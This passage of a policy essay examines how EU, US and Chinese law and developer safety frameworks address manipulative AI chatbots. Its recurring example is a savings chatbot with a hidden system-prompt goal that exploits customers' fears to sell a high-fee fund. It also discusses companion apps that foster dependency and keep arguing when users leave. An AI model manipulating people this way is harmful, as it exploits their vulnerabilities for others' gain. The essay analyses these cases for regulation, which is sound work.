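The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, but it must be significant. The European Commission would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it accumulates or can be reversed. The effect on each individual must also be significant, so a company that cheats a million people out of one euro each probably hasn't broken this rule, although it may have broken others.

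Risk by itself is hard to classify as harm. If the fund does well, customers may end up richer because the chatbot manipulated them. It makes sense to ask how much harm was likely when they bought it, which depends on the person. A possible 40% loss is serious for someone who needs the money for a house next year.

High charges are easier to assess. Suppose a customer puts €20,000 into the promoted fund, which charges 1.7% a year, when a similar fund charges 0.2%. The difference is about €300 in the first year. But if both funds grow by 5% a year before charges, the customer will have about €12,800 less after 20 years. Whether the loss counts as significant may depend on how many years the authority considers.

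This threshold excludes much of the manipulation described earlier. A reply that keeps someone on a companion app for another 82 seconds does no significant harm on its own. The Commission's example of a companion that could break the rule is one that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a companion that uses human-like features to increase engagement but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Most real companions probably fall between these two examples.

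The Commission also gives an example similar to the smoker's agreement discussed earlier. It says a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts.

### Which evidence proves what

The table shows what each kind of evidence could establish about the savings chatbot.

| What has to be shown | Outcomes of a randomised comparison | Transcripts | Instructions and training records |
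|---|---|---|---|
| A banned technique | No | Often | Sometimes |
| An aim of distorting behaviour | No | Rarely | Yes, if someone wrote it down |
| A change in decisions | Yes, for a group | No | No |
| Impaired judgement | Only if good reasons can't explain the change | Partly | Rarely |
| Significant harm | Yes, if researchers follow the money | Rarely | No |
| A lack of precautions | No | No | Yes |

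Article 5 covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so an authority that can prove the effect doesn't need the system prompt. An authority that has the prompt needs less evidence of the effect, but it still has to show that significant harm was likely.

The law also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The European Commission writes that a system's opacity "may affect the conclusion regarding this causal link", but doesn't explain which way. If opacity counts against the authority, companies will have a reason to keep poor records. It would be better to count opacity against a company that could have kept good records.

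An authority would normally ask how the chatbot affects an average member of the group it targets, which experiments can measure well. A customer seeking compensation would usually have to show that the chatbot changed their own decision, and we can't tell from an average effect which customers would have bought the fund anyway.

The Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is so personalised that an average means little. This is fair to someone whose fear the chatbot exploited. But nobody can run a randomised experiment on one person's single decision, so the individual test is available mainly where the evidence is weakest. An authority could strengthen its case with a transcript showing that the chatbot kept returning to the fear, and a record of what the customer wanted beforehand.

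### Groups the law protects and weaknesses it leaves out

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" and distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An authority doesn't have to prove that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law presumes that people with these vulnerabilities are less able to protect themselves. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that targets deceptive investment schemes at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. If the savings chatbot pushed its fund hardest on confused pensioners, this ban would be the easier one to use.

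Article 5(1)(b) covers people in extreme poverty and may cover people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). A newly widowed customer who is frightened of running out of money may therefore have no protection under Article 5(1)(b) unless they also belong to a listed group.

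In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tegan Cohen criticised the draft Act for focusing on subliminal techniques and weaknesses that whole groups share, when AI can find an individual's weaknesses. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann made a related criticism in *Regulating AI* (2024) and proposed changes to both bans.

The final text addresses part of this criticism. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments extended the ban on subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones, added financial harm to the harms covered, and added a person's social or economic situation to the protected vulnerabilities. The final version also covers unintended effects. Without these changes, the savings chatbot would probably have been legal under the Act, because it shows no hidden images and causes only financial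 harm.

The criticism still applies to Article 5(1)(b), which protects an individual only if their vulnerability is due to one of the listed characteristics. Individual weaknesses come under Article 5(1)(a), which requires proof of the technique and the impairment. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and includes some very subjective elements. But a ban on exploiting any weakness would be hard to distinguish from a ban on advertising, so some threshold seems unavoidable.

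### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Ordinary consumer law may be a greater legal risk for the savings company. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise take. Authorities don't have to prove significant harm or show that anyone's behaviour changed. The European Commission cites a 2024 ruling that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's judgement, which makes it harder for a company to argue that reasonable customers would have seen through its chatbot.

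The Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, and it leaves out practices already covered by the 2005 directive or by data protection law. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive and close this gap. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban any trader's online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

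The proposal also lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. In a leaked draft described by Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, the list included constantly pressing users to change a choice they have already made and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted them. The list seems to be written for shopping, but it might apply to companion apps. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so an app that keeps arguing after a user says goodbye could be pressing them to reverse a choice. It isn't clear whether a chatbot's replies would count as part of its interface.

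Article 17 covers addictive features, including certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that it mostly just requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where users must work through settings to protect themselves. An off switch would also do little for someone who has become attached to a companion and doesn't want to switch it off.

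Commentators disagree about what the proposal would do for vulnerable people. Its definition includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, since tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to pressure. The widowed customer might meet this definition, but someone who is lonely for an evening probably wouldn't. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on such advertising doesn't contain one.

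### Rules for companion chatbots

Another EU proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would cover companion and general chatbots that children can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, chatbots couldn't reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Without that exception, a child could be in danger if they mentioned suicidal thoughts one day and the chatbot had no access to that conversation the next.

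The proposal fits companion apps better than Article 5 does, because it accounts for how harmless-looking replies can add up to a harmful relationship. But it is hard to apply, since providers would have to predict when attachment will turn into dependency, and researchers don't agree on how to measure either. Roeingh notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address how developers train models. A developer could therefore remove every feature designed to create dependency and still train the model on user approval, which may produce the same behaviour.

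California and New York have focused on disclosure and suicide risk. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and adds a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Both laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Legislators removed a restriction on rewards given at unpredictable intervals from an earlier version of California's bill.

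Neither law would do much about a hidden goal, since labelling a chatbot as an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Both laws also exclude chatbots used only for customer service, and the savings company would probably describe its chatbot that way.

China's internet regulator went much further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft prohibited inducing users to make unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps". It also prohibited making addiction or the replacement of human company a design goal, and barred providers of emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. The last rule addresses the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found, and an inspector could check compliance by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times. The ban on inducing "unreasonable decisions" is much vaguer and gives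 a government wide discretion over what counts as unreasonable.

### What developers have promised to test

The laws above mostly apply to products. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models behind them. The code is voluntary, but following it helps developers show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must evaluate their models, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

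The code focuses mainly on the strategic manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that helped someone mislead millions of voters would clearly fall within that focus, but one that lets a savings company mislead its customers might not, even if each customer loses thousands of euros.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, has included a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm at scale could reasonably result. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues show what a test of this can measure. But we can't tell from an odds ratio of 3.44 for switching between imaginary funds how much harm the same model could do to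 real savers. The company therefore has to use a good deal of judgement to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

Companies can also change their own thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said it would address the risk in other ways, such as through its usage rules. A promise that a company can withdraw is weaker than a law, although the company may update it faster when the evidence changes.

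### Banning techniques, banning effects and requiring tests

A blacklist of techniques is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, because an inspector can look for a fake notification without having to establish its effect on users. But it is also easy to avoid, because an operator can give the model only a goal and leave the tactics to it. A blacklist would also miss dull descriptions of rival products, which no legislature will ban but which seem to have caused much of the effect in the book experiment.

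A ban on effects covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet, including ones a model learns in training. It can also cover a chatbot whose workings nobody understands, because a randomised comparison can measure an effect without anyone knowing what causes it. But usually only the company can run that comparison on its real customers, and if authorities could act only on measured effects, the company would be safest not measuring them. The European Commission reduces the incentive to avoid measurement by asking whether a company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it.

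Duties to test and disclose could supply the missing evidence if they cover the right things. The code of practice requires developers to test their models, but the savings company's hidden goal is in a system prompt that the developer may never have read. It would be more useful to require the savings company to keep every version of its instructions, compare its chatbot with a neutral one on a random sample of customers, and show the results to the regulator on request. This would be too expensive for a small shop, and perhaps pointless for a chatbot that recommends batteries. The duty seems reasonable for a business that advises thousands of people on their savings, especially since companies already run such comparisons to see which version sells more.
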